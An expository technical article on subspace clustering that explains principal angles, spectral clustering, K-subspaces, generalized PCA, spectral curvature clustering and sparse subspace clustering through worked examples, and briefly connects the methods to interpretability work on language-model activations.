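# Sparse subspace clustering and union-of-subspaces models of data

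## Unions of subspaces and the clustering problem

Subspace clustering sorts unlabelled data points into groups so that each group lies on or near its own low-dimensional subspace, such as a line, a plane, or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The union-of-subspaces model is the assumption that the data lie on several such subspaces and leave most of the surrounding space empty. Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, take their main examples from computer vision. Photographs of one face under changing light lie near a single low-dimensional subspace, so photographs of several people's faces lie near a union of subspaces. Points tracked through a video of several moving rigid objects also lie near a union of subspaces.

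Data in other fields have the same structure. *A Geometric Analysis of Subspace Clustering with Outliers* (Soltanolkotabi and Candès, 2012) mentions handwritten digits and blood tests on newborns. Shifting, rotating, scaling or thickening one digit traces out a curved surface of about 7 dimensions, which a 12-dimensional flat approximates well. In the blood tests, each metabolic disease links its own set of measured factors, so babies with the same disease fall near the same subspace.

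### What there is to find

A data point is a list of $n$ numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, so it is a vector in a space of $n$ dimensions, where $n$ is called the ambient dimension. The span of a set of vectors is the set of all vectors obtained by scaling them and adding the results. A linear subspace is a nonempty set of vectors in which scaling a vector or adding two vectors always gives another vector in the set, so it must contain the origin. A basis is a smallest set of vectors that spans the subspace, and the subspace's dimension $d$ is the number of vectors in a basis. A line through the origin has dimension 1, and a plane through the origin has dimension 2.

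An affine subspace is a linear subspace $S$ shifted by a fixed vector $\mu$. *Algebraic Clustering of Affine Subspaces* (Tsakiris and Vidal, 2015) points out that data cannot determine $\mu$ completely, because adding any vector in $S$ to $\mu$ gives the same affine subspace. Only the component of $\mu$ orthogonal to $S$ is uniquely determined.

One can treat an affine subspace of dimension $d$ as part of the linear subspace of dimension $d+1$ that also contains the origin, but this can make different subspaces indistinguishable. Elhamifar and Vidal give the example of the vertical lines $x=-1$ and $x=+1$ in the plane. Each line, together with the origin, spans the whole plane, so the two can no longer be told apart. It is safer to put an extra coordinate, always equal to 1, in front of every point. The lines then consist of points $(1,-1,y)$ and $(1,1,y)$, which span two different planes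 in three-dimensional space. This makes the problem solvable, but not easy, because the planes still share the $y$ direction. Most of the theory concerns linear subspaces, and "subspace" without an adjective means a linear one.

In the subspace clustering problem, $N$ points in $n$ dimensions lie on $L$ unknown subspaces $S_1,\dots,S_L$ of dimensions $d_1,\dots,d_L$. The task is to find, from the points alone, the number $L$, the dimensions, a basis for each subspace, and which points belong to which subspace.

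Subspace clustering requires finding both the subspaces and the points that belong to each, and either would be easy to find given the other. If the subspaces were known, one could assign each point to the nearest, and if the memberships were known, one could run principal component analysis (PCA) on each group. PCA finds the single subspace closest to a set of points. *Robust subspace clustering* (Soltanolkotabi, Elhamifar and Candès, 2014) illustrates the difficulty with gene expression in cancer cell lines. If each tumour type has its own subspace and the tumours are labelled, PCA is enough, but in the clustering problem the labels are unknown.

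K-means, the usual algorithm for grouping points by distance, can fail on data as simple as points on two crossing lines. It places $k$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. Suppose the data are twelve points, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin in both directions along the horizontal and vertical axes, and each axis is one group. The point $(1,0)$ is about 1.4 from $(0,1)$, which is in the other group, but 4 from $(-3,0)$, which is in its own. Both groups have their mean at the origin, so the two correct centres would coincide. No other pair of centres works either, because two distinct centres divide the plane along a straight line, and no straight line separates the points on one axis from those on the other.

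A single PCA does no better. On these twelve points, the squared lengths of the projections add up to 28 along every line through the origin, half of the total of 56, so no direction is better than another. If the lines cross at 60 degrees instead, the best direction is the bisector of that angle, which follows neither line. Keeping two components returns the whole plane. In general, as Soltanolkotabi and colleagues point out, data from a union of low-dimensional subspaces may not have low rank, because the subspaces together can span the whole space.

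### How close two subspaces are

Any method will struggle when two subspaces nearly coincide, so the theory needs a measure of closeness. Two lines have one angle between them. Larger subspaces have several, the principal angles. The first comes from the closest pair of directions, one in each subspace:

$$\cos\theta^{(1)}=\max_{u\in S,\;v\in S'}\frac{u^\top v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Each subsequent angle comes from the same search, restricted to directions at right angles to those already chosen. The process ends when the smaller subspace has no directions left, which gives $m=\min(d,d')$ angles. In practice, people compute the angles without searching. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are orthonormal bases (unit vectors at right angles to one another) of the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of $U^\top U'$, the factors by which that matrix stretches space along its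 principal directions.

Affinity condenses the angles into one number, the root mean square of their cosines:

$$\operatorname{aff}(S,S')=\sqrt{\frac{\cos^2\theta^{(1)}+\cdots+\cos^2\theta^{(m)}}{m}}.$$

The affinity between two subspaces is 0 when they are orthogonal and 1 when one contains the other. Two lines at 60 degrees have affinity 0.5. Two planes in three-dimensional space that meet in a line at an angle $\varphi$ have principal angles 0 and $\varphi$, so their affinity is $\sqrt{(1+\cos^2\varphi)/2}$. Its minimum, reached when the planes are perpendicular, is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. The first principal angle is zero for every such pair, whatever $\varphi$ is. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues therefore prefer affinity, which averages over all the principal angles and so reflects how much the subspaces overlap.

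If one random unit vector is drawn from each subspace, the average of their squared inner product is the squared affinity divided by the larger of the two dimensions. Affinity values from different papers may not be directly comparable, because Soltanolkotabi and Candès, two years earlier, defined affinity without dividing by $m$. For subspaces of equal dimension $d$, their version has a maximum of $\sqrt{d}$ rather than 1.

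### Independent, disjoint and overlapping subspaces

Closeness is measured between two subspaces at a time, but guarantees for clustering methods also depend on the arrangement of the whole collection. Researchers distinguish three such arrangements.

Subspaces are independent when their dimensions add up to the dimension of their joint span. The three coordinate axes of ordinary space are independent, because each has dimension 1 and their span has dimension 3. Subspaces are disjoint when every pair meets only at the origin. Three different lines through the origin of a plane are disjoint but not independent, because their dimensions add up to 3 and their span has dimension 2. If the lines are the two axes and the diagonal, for example, the point $(1,1)$ on the diagonal is the sum of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ on the axes. When subspaces are independent, no nonzero point in one can be written as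 a combination of points from the others, which makes independence a convenient assumption for methods that express points through other points.

Overlapping subspaces share at least a line. Two different planes through the origin of three-dimensional space always overlap, because their dimensions add up to more than 3. Wang, Wang and Singh (2016), in *Graph Connectivity in Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering*, order the three cases from the strongest assumption to the weakest, which allows subspaces to intersect as long as none contains another. Independence alone is enough for some guarantees, but the weaker assumptions usually need further conditions on the angles between subspaces or on the spread of the points.

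Subspaces can be independent only if their dimensions total at most $n$, which is unrealistic when there are many groups. For example, thirty subspaces of dimension 5 in a space of 100 dimensions cannot be independent, because their dimensions total 150. If their orientations are random, they will still be disjoint, because random subspaces intersect in as small a set as their dimensions permit, and 100 dimensions are enough for two subspaces of dimension 5 to meet only at the origin. Disjointness is therefore plausible even with many groups, although real groups that share a common cause of variation will often overlap.

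### Norms and spectral clustering

Many methods first find coefficients and then partition a graph, using standard techniques for both steps. One of these methods is sparse subspace clustering, which reconstructs each point from a few of the others.

Usually infinitely many sets of coefficients rebuild a point equally well, so methods choose one by minimising a norm, a measure of size. The $\ell_0$ norm counts the nonzero entries of a vector, though it is not strictly a norm. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute values of the entries. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. The nuclear norm adds up the singular values of a matrix, and minimising it favours low rank, meaning few independent columns.

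The norms favour different solutions when we write the number 4 as a linear combination of 1 and 2. The coefficients $(4,0)$ and $(0,2)$ both have $\ell_0$ norm 1, the smallest possible. The smallest $\ell_1$ norm is 2, at $(0,2)$, which also has one nonzero entry. The smallest $\ell_2$ norm is about 1.8, at $(0.8,1.6)$, which uses both numbers. The $\ell_1$ norm is popular because finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, whereas minimising $\ell_1$ is a convex problem, so every local minimum is a global one, and it still tends to give sparse solutions.

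The graph comes next. Each data point is a node, and an edge with a nonnegative weight $w_{ij}$ joins points $i$ and $j$, heavier for more similar pairs. Many papers call this an affinity graph; Soltanolkotabi and colleagues say "similarity graph" to keep the word affinity for subspaces. Spectral clustering divides such a graph into $k$ groups. In the simplest version that von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, describes, the steps are these:

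1. Add up the weights at each node to get its degree, put the degrees on the diagonal of an otherwise empty matrix, and subtract the matrix of weights $W$. The result is the graph's Laplacian.
2. Compute the $k$ eigenvectors of the Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix merely stretches, and its eigenvalue is the factor.)
3. Write these eigenvectors side by side as the columns of a table with $N$ rows. Row $i$ supplies $k$ new coordinates for point $i$.
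4. Run k-means on the rows.

The reason it works is an identity. For any assignment of a number $f_i$ to each node, multiplying the Laplacian by the vector $f$ on both sides gives

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(f_i-f_j)^2 .$$

This is zero only if $f$ takes the same value at both ends of every edge, making it constant on each connected piece of the graph. The number of zero eigenvalues therefore equals the number of connected pieces. For example, if four points have one edge joining 1 to 2 and another joining 3 to 4, the Laplacian has two zero eigenvalues, with eigenvectors $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. Points 1 and 2 then have the new coordinates $(1,0)$, and points 3 and 4 have $(0,1)$, so k-means separates the two pairs.

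With real data the pieces rarely separate so cleanly. Weak edges between groups turn the zero eigenvalues into small positive ones. A common way to guess the number of groups is to look for a gap between the small eigenvalues and the rest. Elhamifar and Vidal use a normalised variant, which rescales the Laplacian by the degrees and scales each row of coordinates to length one.

Spectral clustering does not correct a bad graph. If the twelve points on the crossing lines were joined by distance, edges around the origin would connect the two lines, and spectral clustering would make the same mistake as k-means. Subspace clustering therefore depends almost entirely on finding weights that connect points of the same subspace, whether they are near or far apart.

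### When a partition means something

A partition in which every point lies exactly on its assigned subspace is not by itself evidence that the data came from a union of subspaces, because every dataset has such a partition. The lines through the origin and each point fit the data exactly, using up to $N$ subspaces of dimension 1. A single subspace of dimension $n$ also fits all the points exactly.

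Wang and colleagues show that less trivial partitions also always exist. Their construction starts with the smallest dimension. It finds the largest set of points that share a subspace of that dimension, sets them aside as a group, and repeats until it finds no more groups of that dimension, then moves to the next higher one. For any dataset, the procedure eventually assigns every point to a group. They call the result a minimal union-of-subspace structure. It may not be unique, because a point in the intersection of two subspaces of equal dimension can be assigned to either.

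Having too few points makes matters worse. Tsakiris and Vidal consider two planes in three-dimensional space with two points on each. Any two points, together with the origin, determine a plane, so pairing the four points differently gives another pair of planes that also fits perfectly. A third point on one of the planes removes the ambiguity. This can be checked by counting equations. A pair of planes is the set where a quadratic expression in three variables vanishes. The expression has six coefficients, and each data point supplies one equation, so four points leave a family of solutions, while five determine the expression up to scale.

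Any $d$ points lie on some subspace of dimension $d$, so the first $d$ points on such a subspace are not evidence of structure, but each point after that is. If data in a high-dimensional space can be partitioned into a few low-dimensional subspaces, each holding many times more points than its dimension, that is a real finding, because scattered points would almost never allow it. Noisy data need a stricter standard, because points only have to lie near a subspace, and the analyst must choose how near. A sensible further check is whether new points, not used in the fitting, also fall on the subspaces.

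Some ambiguity can remain even with many points. Heckel and Bölcskei (2013), in *Robust Subspace Clustering via Thresholding*, describe a plane whose points crowd towards two directions. Such data can sensibly be described as one plane or as two lines. The right choice depends on what the groups are for, or on outside knowledge of how the data arose, because the geometry alone does not determine it.

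### Why interpretability researchers care

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a trained neural network represent, and their data resemble the input to the subspace clustering problem. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one input token (a word or part of a word), so a large body of text yields millions of unlabelled points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Many researchers believe that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features directions that are not quite orthogonal, which is called superposition. Researchers usually separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction with its coefficient is called a latent. Latents are one-dimensional by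 construction, but Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features are not. They define a multidimensional feature as one whose values fill a plane or something larger, and which no rotation and shift of the axes can split into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. One of their examples is a circle of weekdays. They treat latitude and longitude as separable, so those would be two features that share a plane. If multidimensional features exist, clustering the activations directly might find their planes, although an activation that sums many features need not lie on the plane of any one of them. In recent work along these lines, Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into thousands of regions, each with its own centre and its own few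 directions of variation. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering known concepts from activations, tests a model of that kind with 9,000 components alongside sparse autoencoders.

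## Methods that fit the subspaces directly

The subspaces and the groups are each easy to find given the other, so the simplest methods start with a guess at one and repeatedly update each from the other. Two later methods try to avoid the initial guess. Generalized PCA fits polynomials to all the data at once, and spectral curvature clustering tests small sets of points for flatness.

### K-subspaces

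K-subspaces is k-means with subspaces in place of centres. The user chooses the number of groups $L$ and the dimensions $d_1,\dots,d_L$. The algorithm then looks for groups $C_\ell$ and matrices $U_\ell$, whose orthonormal columns span the subspaces, that minimise

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i\in C_\ell}\left\|x_i-U_\ell U_\ell^\top x_i\right\|^2 .$$

The vector $U_\ell U_\ell^\top x_i$ is the projection of $x_i$ onto the subspace, so each term is a squared distance from a point to its subspace. From a starting guess, the algorithm repeats two steps:

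1. Run PCA on each group and keep the first $d_\ell$ directions.
2. Move each point to the nearest of the resulting subspaces.

Neither step can increase the sum, and $N$ points have only finitely many groupings, so the process converges. *k-Plane Clustering* (Mangasarian and Bradley, 1998) introduced a version for hyperplanes, which have dimension $n-1$. The refit then only has to find the hyperplane's normal vector, which is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the group's points. On breast cancer records, this method produced groups with well-separated survival curves, while k-means did not. *Nearest q-Flat to m Points* (Tseng, 2000) extended the refit to flats (affine subspaces) of any dimension below $n$.

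K-subspaces easily clusters the twelve points on two crossing axes that k-means fails to separate. Unless both starting lines make the same angle with the horizontal axis, one is nearer to the horizontal points and the other to the vertical points, so the first assignment is already correct.

Planes are harder, because points on one plane can be closest to different candidate planes. For example, $(1,1,0)$, $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,-1,0)$ lie on a horizontal plane, and $(0,1,1)$, $(0,0,1)$ and $(0,1,-1)$ lie on a vertical one. Suppose the starting guess groups $(0,1,1)$ with the first two horizontal points and $(1,-1,0)$ with the last two vertical points. PCA then gives planes with normals of about $(0.33,-0.59,0.74)$ and $(0.74,0.59,0.33)$. The misplaced points $(0,1,1)$ and $(1,-1,0)$ are each 0.15 from the plane of their wrong group and 0.92 from the other. The four remaining points are also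 nearest to the plane of their current group, so no point changes group and the algorithm stops with a total squared error of 0.40, although the correct grouping has an error of zero.

Such local minima are common in practice. Amaldi and Coniglio (2013), in *A distance-based point-reassignment heuristic for the k-hyperplane clustering problem*, improved on the solutions of Mangasarian and Bradley's algorithm by 54% on average on their largest problems. The difficulty comes more from the search than from the objective. As *Subspace Clustering using Ensembles of K-Subspaces* (2017) points out, the best solution on noiseless data does not depend on how close the subspaces are. But finding it is NP-hard in the worst case.

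The objective is no help in choosing $L$ or the dimensions. Raising any of them can only lower the smallest achievable error.

### Mixtures of probabilistic PCA and of factor analysers

K-subspaces treats every subspace as endless and assigns each point to exactly one. A mixture model gives each group a location and a spread, and assigns points by probability. A point from group $k$ has the form

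$$x=\mu_k+W_k z+\varepsilon .$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the group's centre, $W_k$ is an $n \times d$ matrix whose columns span the directions in which the group varies, $z$ is a vector of $d$ independent standard normal variables, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise. Probabilistic PCA assumes the noise has equal variance in every direction. Factor analysis gives each coordinate its own noise variance, so one unusually noisy coordinate need not tilt the fitted subspace.

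In both models, group $k$ is a Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $C_k=W_kW_k^\top+\Psi_k$, where $\Psi_k$ is the diagonal matrix of noise variances. This covariance has far fewer parameters than an unrestricted one. With $n=1{,}000$ and $d=10$, $W_k$ has 10,000 entries, while a general covariance matrix has 500,500 distinct entries.

If $\pi_k$ is the share of points in group $k$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $x$ came from it:

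$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_k,C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_j,C_j)} ,$$

where $\mathcal N(x;\mu,C)$ is the Gaussian density at $x$. Suppose two equally common groups lie along the axes of the plane, both centred on the origin, with variance 4 along their axis and 0.25 across it. The point $(1,0.5)$ belongs to the horizontal group with probability 0.80, and $(3,0.5)$ belongs to it almost certainly. The point $(0.2,0.1)$, close to the crossing, gets 0.51. K-subspaces would assign all three to the horizontal line without distinction.

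The usual fitting procedure, expectation maximisation (EM), computes these probabilities, refits every group with each point weighted by its probability of belonging to that group, and repeats. *Sketched Subspace Clustering* (2017) describes the mixture of probabilistic PCA as the soft counterpart of K-subspaces. If all groups share one noise variance and it shrinks to zero, the probabilities tend to 0 and 1, and each point goes to the nearest flat.

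Like K-subspaces, EM converges to a nearby optimum, which may be a poor one. The user must still choose $L$ and $d$, but can compare choices by how probable the fitted model makes new data. Elhamifar and Vidal also note that the method assumes points are Gaussian within each subspace, which real groups may violate. The approach is still used, and Shafran and colleagues fit regions to language-model activations with a mixture of factor analysers.

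### Generalized PCA

Generalized PCA needs no starting guess. In *Generalized Principal Component Analysis (GPCA)*, a paper first published in 2005, Vidal, Ma and Sastry (2012) describe all the subspaces at once with polynomials that vanish on every one of them. Because such a polynomial is zero at every data point, one can fit it without knowing which subspace each point is on.

Take the lines $x_2=0$ and $x_1=x_2$ in the plane. The product

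$$p(x)=x_2(x_1-x_2)=x_1x_2-x_2^2$$

is zero on both lines and nowhere else. To recover it from data, start from the general quadratic $c_1x_1^2+c_2x_1x_2+c_3x_2^2$. The data point $(1,0)$ forces $c_1=0$, and $(1,1)$ then forces $c_2=-c_3$, which leaves $p$ up to scale. The unknown coefficients enter linearly, so fitting them is ordinary linear algebra even though the polynomial is curved.

The gradient, here $(x_2,\;x_1-2x_2)$, then gives the normals. At $(1,0)$ it equals $(0,1)$, which is perpendicular to the first line, and at $(1,1)$ it equals $(1,-1)$, which is perpendicular to the second. Each line's own factor is zero on that line, so by the product rule the gradient there is the line's normal times the value of the other factor. At the origin both factors are zero and the gradient vanishes, so points near an intersection give unreliable normals.

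Smaller subspaces need several polynomials. Vidal and colleagues give the example of the vertical line $x_1=x_2=0$ and the horizontal plane $x_3=0$ in three dimensions. Both $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_3$ vanish on the line and the plane. At $(0,0,1)$, on the line, the two gradients are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. They span a two-dimensional space of normals, so the line has dimension $3-2=1$. At $(1,1,0)$, on the plane, both gradients are $(0,0,1)$, so the plane has dimension $3-1=2$. The method thus finds each subspace's dimension without needing it as input.

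With unlabelled data, the algorithm picks a point that appears to lie very close to one subspace, finds that subspace's normals at the point, and divides the polynomials by the corresponding factor. The quotients vanish on the remaining subspaces, so the algorithm repeats the search on them. Finally, it assigns every point to the nearest subspace.

The number of subspaces can also come from the data. For hyperplanes, it is the lowest degree at which some polynomial vanishes on every point. When the subspaces have different dimensions, this degree can be lower than their number. For example, two lines in the plane $x_3=0$, together with the plane $x_1+x_2=0$, make three subspaces, but the quadratic $x_3(x_1+x_2)$ vanishes on all of them. Vidal and colleagues therefore apply the method again inside each subspace it finds, which separates the two lines in the plane $x_3=0$.

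What rules the method out for large problems is the number of coefficients. A polynomial of degree $L$ in $n$ variables, with every term of that degree, has

$$\binom{L+n-1}{n-1}$$

of them. Two lines in the plane need 3, but 10 hyperplanes in 20 dimensions need 20,030,010, and at least 20,030,009 points to determine them. A square matrix of that size would take about 3.2 petabytes at eight bytes per entry. If the subspaces are much smaller than the space around them, one can first project the data to one dimension more than the largest subspace. Almost every such projection keeps the subspaces distinct, and 10 subspaces of dimension 3 would then need only 286 coefficients. Vidal and colleagues leave open which projection is best when the data are noisy. For hyperplanes no reduction is possible.

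Noise causes another difficulty. For hyperplanes, the fit minimises the squared product of a point's distances to all of them, rather than its distance to the nearest one. With two lines, an error of 0.1 from one line therefore counts for more at a point far from the other line than at a point near the crossing.

Generalized PCA may be most useful as a starting point for other methods. Vidal and colleagues drew 200 points from each of up to four random planes in three dimensions and ran 1,000 trials at each noise level. From a single random start, K-subspaces and EM made errors even on noiseless data. Starting them from the generalized PCA solution cut their error by half or more.

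### Spectral curvature clustering

Spectral clustering needs a better similarity than distance, but two points cannot be tested for flatness because they always lie on a line. In general, any $d+1$ points lie on a flat of dimension $d$ (a $d$-flat), so testing for one requires at least $d+2$ points. *Spectral Curvature Clustering (SCC)* (Chen and Lerman, 2008) scores sets of $d+2$ points by their polar curvature, which is zero exactly when the points lie on a common $d$-flat.

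For lines, the sets are triples. The polar curvature of a triangle is its longest side times the square root of the sum of the squared sines of its angles. Three points on a line have curvature 0, and $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have curvature 2. For larger $d$, a ratio of volumes replaces the sine. *Foundations of a Multi-way Spectral Clustering Framework for Hybrid Linear Modeling* (2008) justifies the use of curvature theoretically by showing that, for suitably spread points, the curvatures of random sets can estimate the least-squares error of fitting a flat.

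Chen and Lerman convert the curvature $c$ of a set of points into a similarity $e^{-c^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, which is 1 for a flat set and near 0 for a strongly curved one. The scale $\sigma$ sets how much curvature to tolerate, and the algorithm tries $d+1$ values taken from the data. To compute a weight for each pair of points $i$ and $j$, it takes every set of $d+1$ points, multiplies the similarity of $i$ with that set by the similarity of $j$ with it, and adds up the products. Two points therefore get a large weight when both form nearly flat sets with many of the same groups of $d+1$ points. Ordinary spectral clustering then uses these weights to cluster the points. If every subspace passes through the origin, the origin can replace one of the points in each set.

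The full table of similarities has $N^{d+2}$ entries. For 300 points and $d=4$, that is about $7\times10^{14}$, so the entries must be sampled. With uniform sampling, nearly all the sets drawn mix points from different groups. If there are $L$ equal groups, $d+1$ random points come from the same group with probability of about $1/L^d$, or one in 10,000 for ten groups of dimension 4. The same problem limits random sample consensus (RANSAC), an older method that fits a subspace to $d$ random points and counts how many other points lie close to it.

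Chen and Lerman sample in rounds. They cluster once using random sets, then repeatedly draw new sets from inside the latest clusters and cluster again. On three subspaces of 100 points each, the fitting error quickly fell below the noise level. Uniform sampling did not come close to that level for $d$ above 2, even with 100 times as many sets as points. However, the method again depends on its first guess. For large $d$, where a random first round would need too many sets, Chen and Lerman suggest starting from the output of K-subspaces or a similar algorithm.

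They also compared four methods on simulated data with 5% noise, averaging the results over 500 runs. They gave every method the correct $L$ and $d$, and kept the best of ten random starts for K-subspaces and the mixture model. The table gives the percentage of misclassified points.

| Method | Six lines through the origin, 3 dimensions | Three 4-dimensional subspaces, 6 dimensions | Four affine lines, 2 dimensions | Three 4-dimensional affine flats, 5 dimensions |
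|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-subspaces | 8.0 | 3.1 | 25.5 | 49.3 |
| Mixture of probabilistic PCA | 8.3 | 3.2 | 35.4 | 49.0 |
| Generalized PCA | 39.8 | 31.7 | 29.1 | 30.2 |
| Spectral curvature clustering | 9.9 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 1.4 |

The elaborate similarity did no better than K-subspaces with restarts on linear subspaces, but it did much better on affine flats, partly because the simulation kept the affine clusters from intersecting. K-subspaces left an average distance of about 0.09 between the points and the last set of flats, although the noise was only 0.05, so there were better solutions that ten restarts had not found.

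### Better starts for K-subspaces

Each round of K-subspaces takes time proportional to the number of points, so the method suits large datasets if it can be initialized well. *Scalable Iterative Algorithm for Robust Subspace Clustering* (2015) adapts k-means++, which chooses starting centres one at a time and favours points far from those already chosen. Its method also sums plain distances instead of squared ones, which reduces the influence of distant points.

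*Subspace Clustering using Ensembles of K-Subspaces* combines the groupings from many random starts into a consensus instead of keeping only the best grouping. A single run may misgroup many points, but pairs from the same subspace should be grouped together more often than other pairs, so those frequencies can serve as edge weights for spectral clustering. The consensus can be much more accurate than the best single run.

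Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Recovery Guarantees of the K-Subspaces Method for Subspace Clustering*, proved that K-subspaces finds the correct clusters if it starts close enough to them. Their theorem covers noiseless points drawn at random from subspaces that may overlap but have affinities of at most 0.5. The number of rounds grows very slowly with the number of points $N$, like $\log\log N$. The user supplies an upper limit on the dimension, and the algorithm sets each group's dimension at the largest drop between successive PCA eigenvalues.

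The starting assignment must be very close to count as "close enough". For two groups of equal size and dimension with affinity 0.5, the theorem applies only if the start misplaces at most about one point in 800. Wang, Liu and colleagues propose to find such a start by joining points whose inner product is large in absolute value and running spectral clustering on the resulting graph. They prove that the fraction of misplaced points falls, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log N}$. If the unstated constant in that bound were 1, reaching one misplaced point in 800 would take about $e^{640{,}000}$ points.

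The method does far better than this in experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested it on three, six or nine subspaces of dimension 25 to 30 in a 300-dimensional space, all sharing at least 6 dimensions. It recovered the correct groups within ten rounds from their spectral start, but got stuck on one of the datasets from a random start. On four collections of real images, K-subspaces ranked in the top three of seven methods for both accuracy and speed, although they used random starts on the largest collection, MNIST.

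## Self-expression and the sparse subspace clustering algorithm

Most methods that fit subspaces directly need a good starting guess, the dimensions of the subspaces, or both, but sparse subspace clustering needs neither. Elhamifar and Vidal proposed it in 2009 and developed it at length in 2013. It rebuilds each data point from a few of the others, links points that appear in one another's reconstructions, and divides the resulting graph into groups.

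### Rebuilding a point from few others

Writing a data point as a linear combination of the other data points is known as self-expression. If the $N$ points are the columns of a matrix $X$, then for each point $x_i$ the method looks for a vector of coefficients $c_i$ such that

$$x_i = Xc_i,\qquad c_{ii}=0 .$$

The second condition sets the coefficient of $x_i$ on itself to zero. Without it, every point could be written as 1 times itself, which is sparse but carries no information about the groups.

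Usually infinitely many combinations satisfy these equations, and most of them mix points from different subspaces. Combinations of few points tend to use points from only one subspace. If $x_i$ lies in a subspace of dimension $d$, any $d$ other linearly independent points in that subspace form a basis for it, so they are enough to reconstruct $x_i$. Combinations that include points from other subspaces generally need more points.

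Take two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space, with no data points on the line where they meet. A target point on the first plane can be written as a combination of any two other points on that plane that are not multiples of each other. Two points on the second plane cannot produce the target, because all their combinations stay on the second plane. One point from each plane also fails, unless the one on the first plane is already a multiple of the target. Any combination that produces the target and gives a nonzero coefficient to a point on the second plane therefore uses at least three points.

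The difference grows with the ambient dimension. Suppose thirty subspaces of dimension 5 have random orientations in a space of 100 dimensions. A point can be written as a linear combination of five other points from its own subspace, but a combination that uses fewer than five points from that subspace needs 100 points in total.

This suggests looking for the combination with the fewest points:

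$$\min_{c_i}\ \|c_i\|_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i=Xc_i,\ \ c_{ii}=0 .$$

That problem is NP-hard, so Elhamifar and Vidal minimise the $\ell_1$ norm instead:

$$\min_{c_i}\ \|c_i\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i=Xc_i,\ \ c_{ii}=0 .$$

This $\ell_1$ program is convex, and one can solve it for each point separately. With the solutions as the columns of an $N\times N$ matrix $C$, solving all $N$ programs is equivalent to minimising $\|C\|_1$ subject to $X=XC$ and $\operatorname{diag}(C)=0$.

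This program easily handles the twelve points on two crossing axes, which k-means fails to cluster correctly. The point $(1,0)$ is one third of $(3,0)$, which gives an objective value of 1/3. Points on the vertical axis contribute nothing to the horizontal coordinate of $(1,0)$, so including them would only increase the objective, even though $(0,1)$ is closer to $(1,0)$ than $(3,0)$ is.

### Three lines in a plane

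The $\ell_1$ norm measures the total size of the coefficients rather than their number, so it could in principle favour a combination of many points with small coefficients over one correct point. A small example, adapted from Elhamifar and Vidal, shows how the costs compare. Three lines pass through the origin of a plane at angles of 0, +30 and −30 degrees, and each has two coincident points at distance 1 from the origin:

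- on the middle line, $x_1=x_2=(1,0)$
- on the upper line, $x_3=x_4=(0.866,\,0.5)$
- on the lower line, $x_5=x_6=(0.866,\,-0.5)$

The lines are disjoint but not independent, so one can rebuild $x_1$ correctly or incorrectly. The correct way is $x_1=1\cdot x_2$, which costs 1. The incorrect way uses one point from each outer line with equal coefficients $a$. Their vertical parts cancel, and their horizontal parts add up to $2a\cos 30^\circ$. This must equal 1, so $a=0.577$ and the cost is

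$$2a=\frac{1}{\cos 30^\circ}=1.155 .$$

The $\ell_1$ program therefore selects the twin. A coefficient of size 1 contributes at most 1 to the horizontal coordinate if it is on the twin and at most 0.866 if it is on any outer point. Any combination that reaches a horizontal coordinate of 1 therefore has an $\ell_1$ norm of at least 1, and only the twin by itself achieves that minimum. The same argument, applied along the direction of an outer line, shows that the program also rebuilds each outer point from its own twin.

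For a general angle $\theta$ between the middle line and each outer one, the coefficients of the incorrect combination have an $\ell_1$ norm of $1/\cos\theta$. This is more than 1 for every angle between 0 and 90 degrees, so with exact data the program always selects the twin. At 5 degrees, however, the norm is only 1.004, and a slight error in the data could make the program select the incorrect combination instead.

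The result also depends on how far the points are from the origin. If the outer points were at distance 2, they would need coefficients only half as large. The absolute values of the coefficients in the incorrect combination would then sum to 0.577, and the program would select that combination instead of the twin. Elhamifar and Vidal therefore suggest first scaling every point to distance 1 from the origin. This does not change the correct grouping, because a multiple of a point stays on the same linear subspace.

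### From coefficients to clusters

The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Solve the $\ell_1$ program for every point and collect the coefficients in $C$.
2. Divide each column of $C$ by its largest absolute entry.
3. Build a similarity graph with weights $W=|C|+|C|^\top$, where the bars mean the absolute value of each entry.
4. Apply spectral clustering to the graph, using the normalised Laplacian.

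The optional second step matters when points have different lengths. On the crossing axes, $(1,0)$ has a coefficient of 1/3 on $(3,0)$, while $(3,0)$ has a coefficient of −1 on $(-3,0)$. Spectral clustering penalizes cutting strong edges more than weak ones, so without this step the first link would count for less simply because $(1,0)$ is short. After the division, the largest coefficient for every point has size 1.

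The third step removes signs and directions. The weights use absolute values because a coefficient of −1 indicates a shared line just as strongly as a coefficient of 1. Adding the transpose is necessary because the links may go only one way. For example, the solution for $(1,0)$ can contain $(3,0)$, but the solution for $(3,0)$ contains only $(-3,0)$. With the sum, an edge joins two points if either appears in the other's solution. Elhamifar and Vidal report that requiring $C$ to be symmetric from the start makes the program harder to solve and gives no better results in practice.

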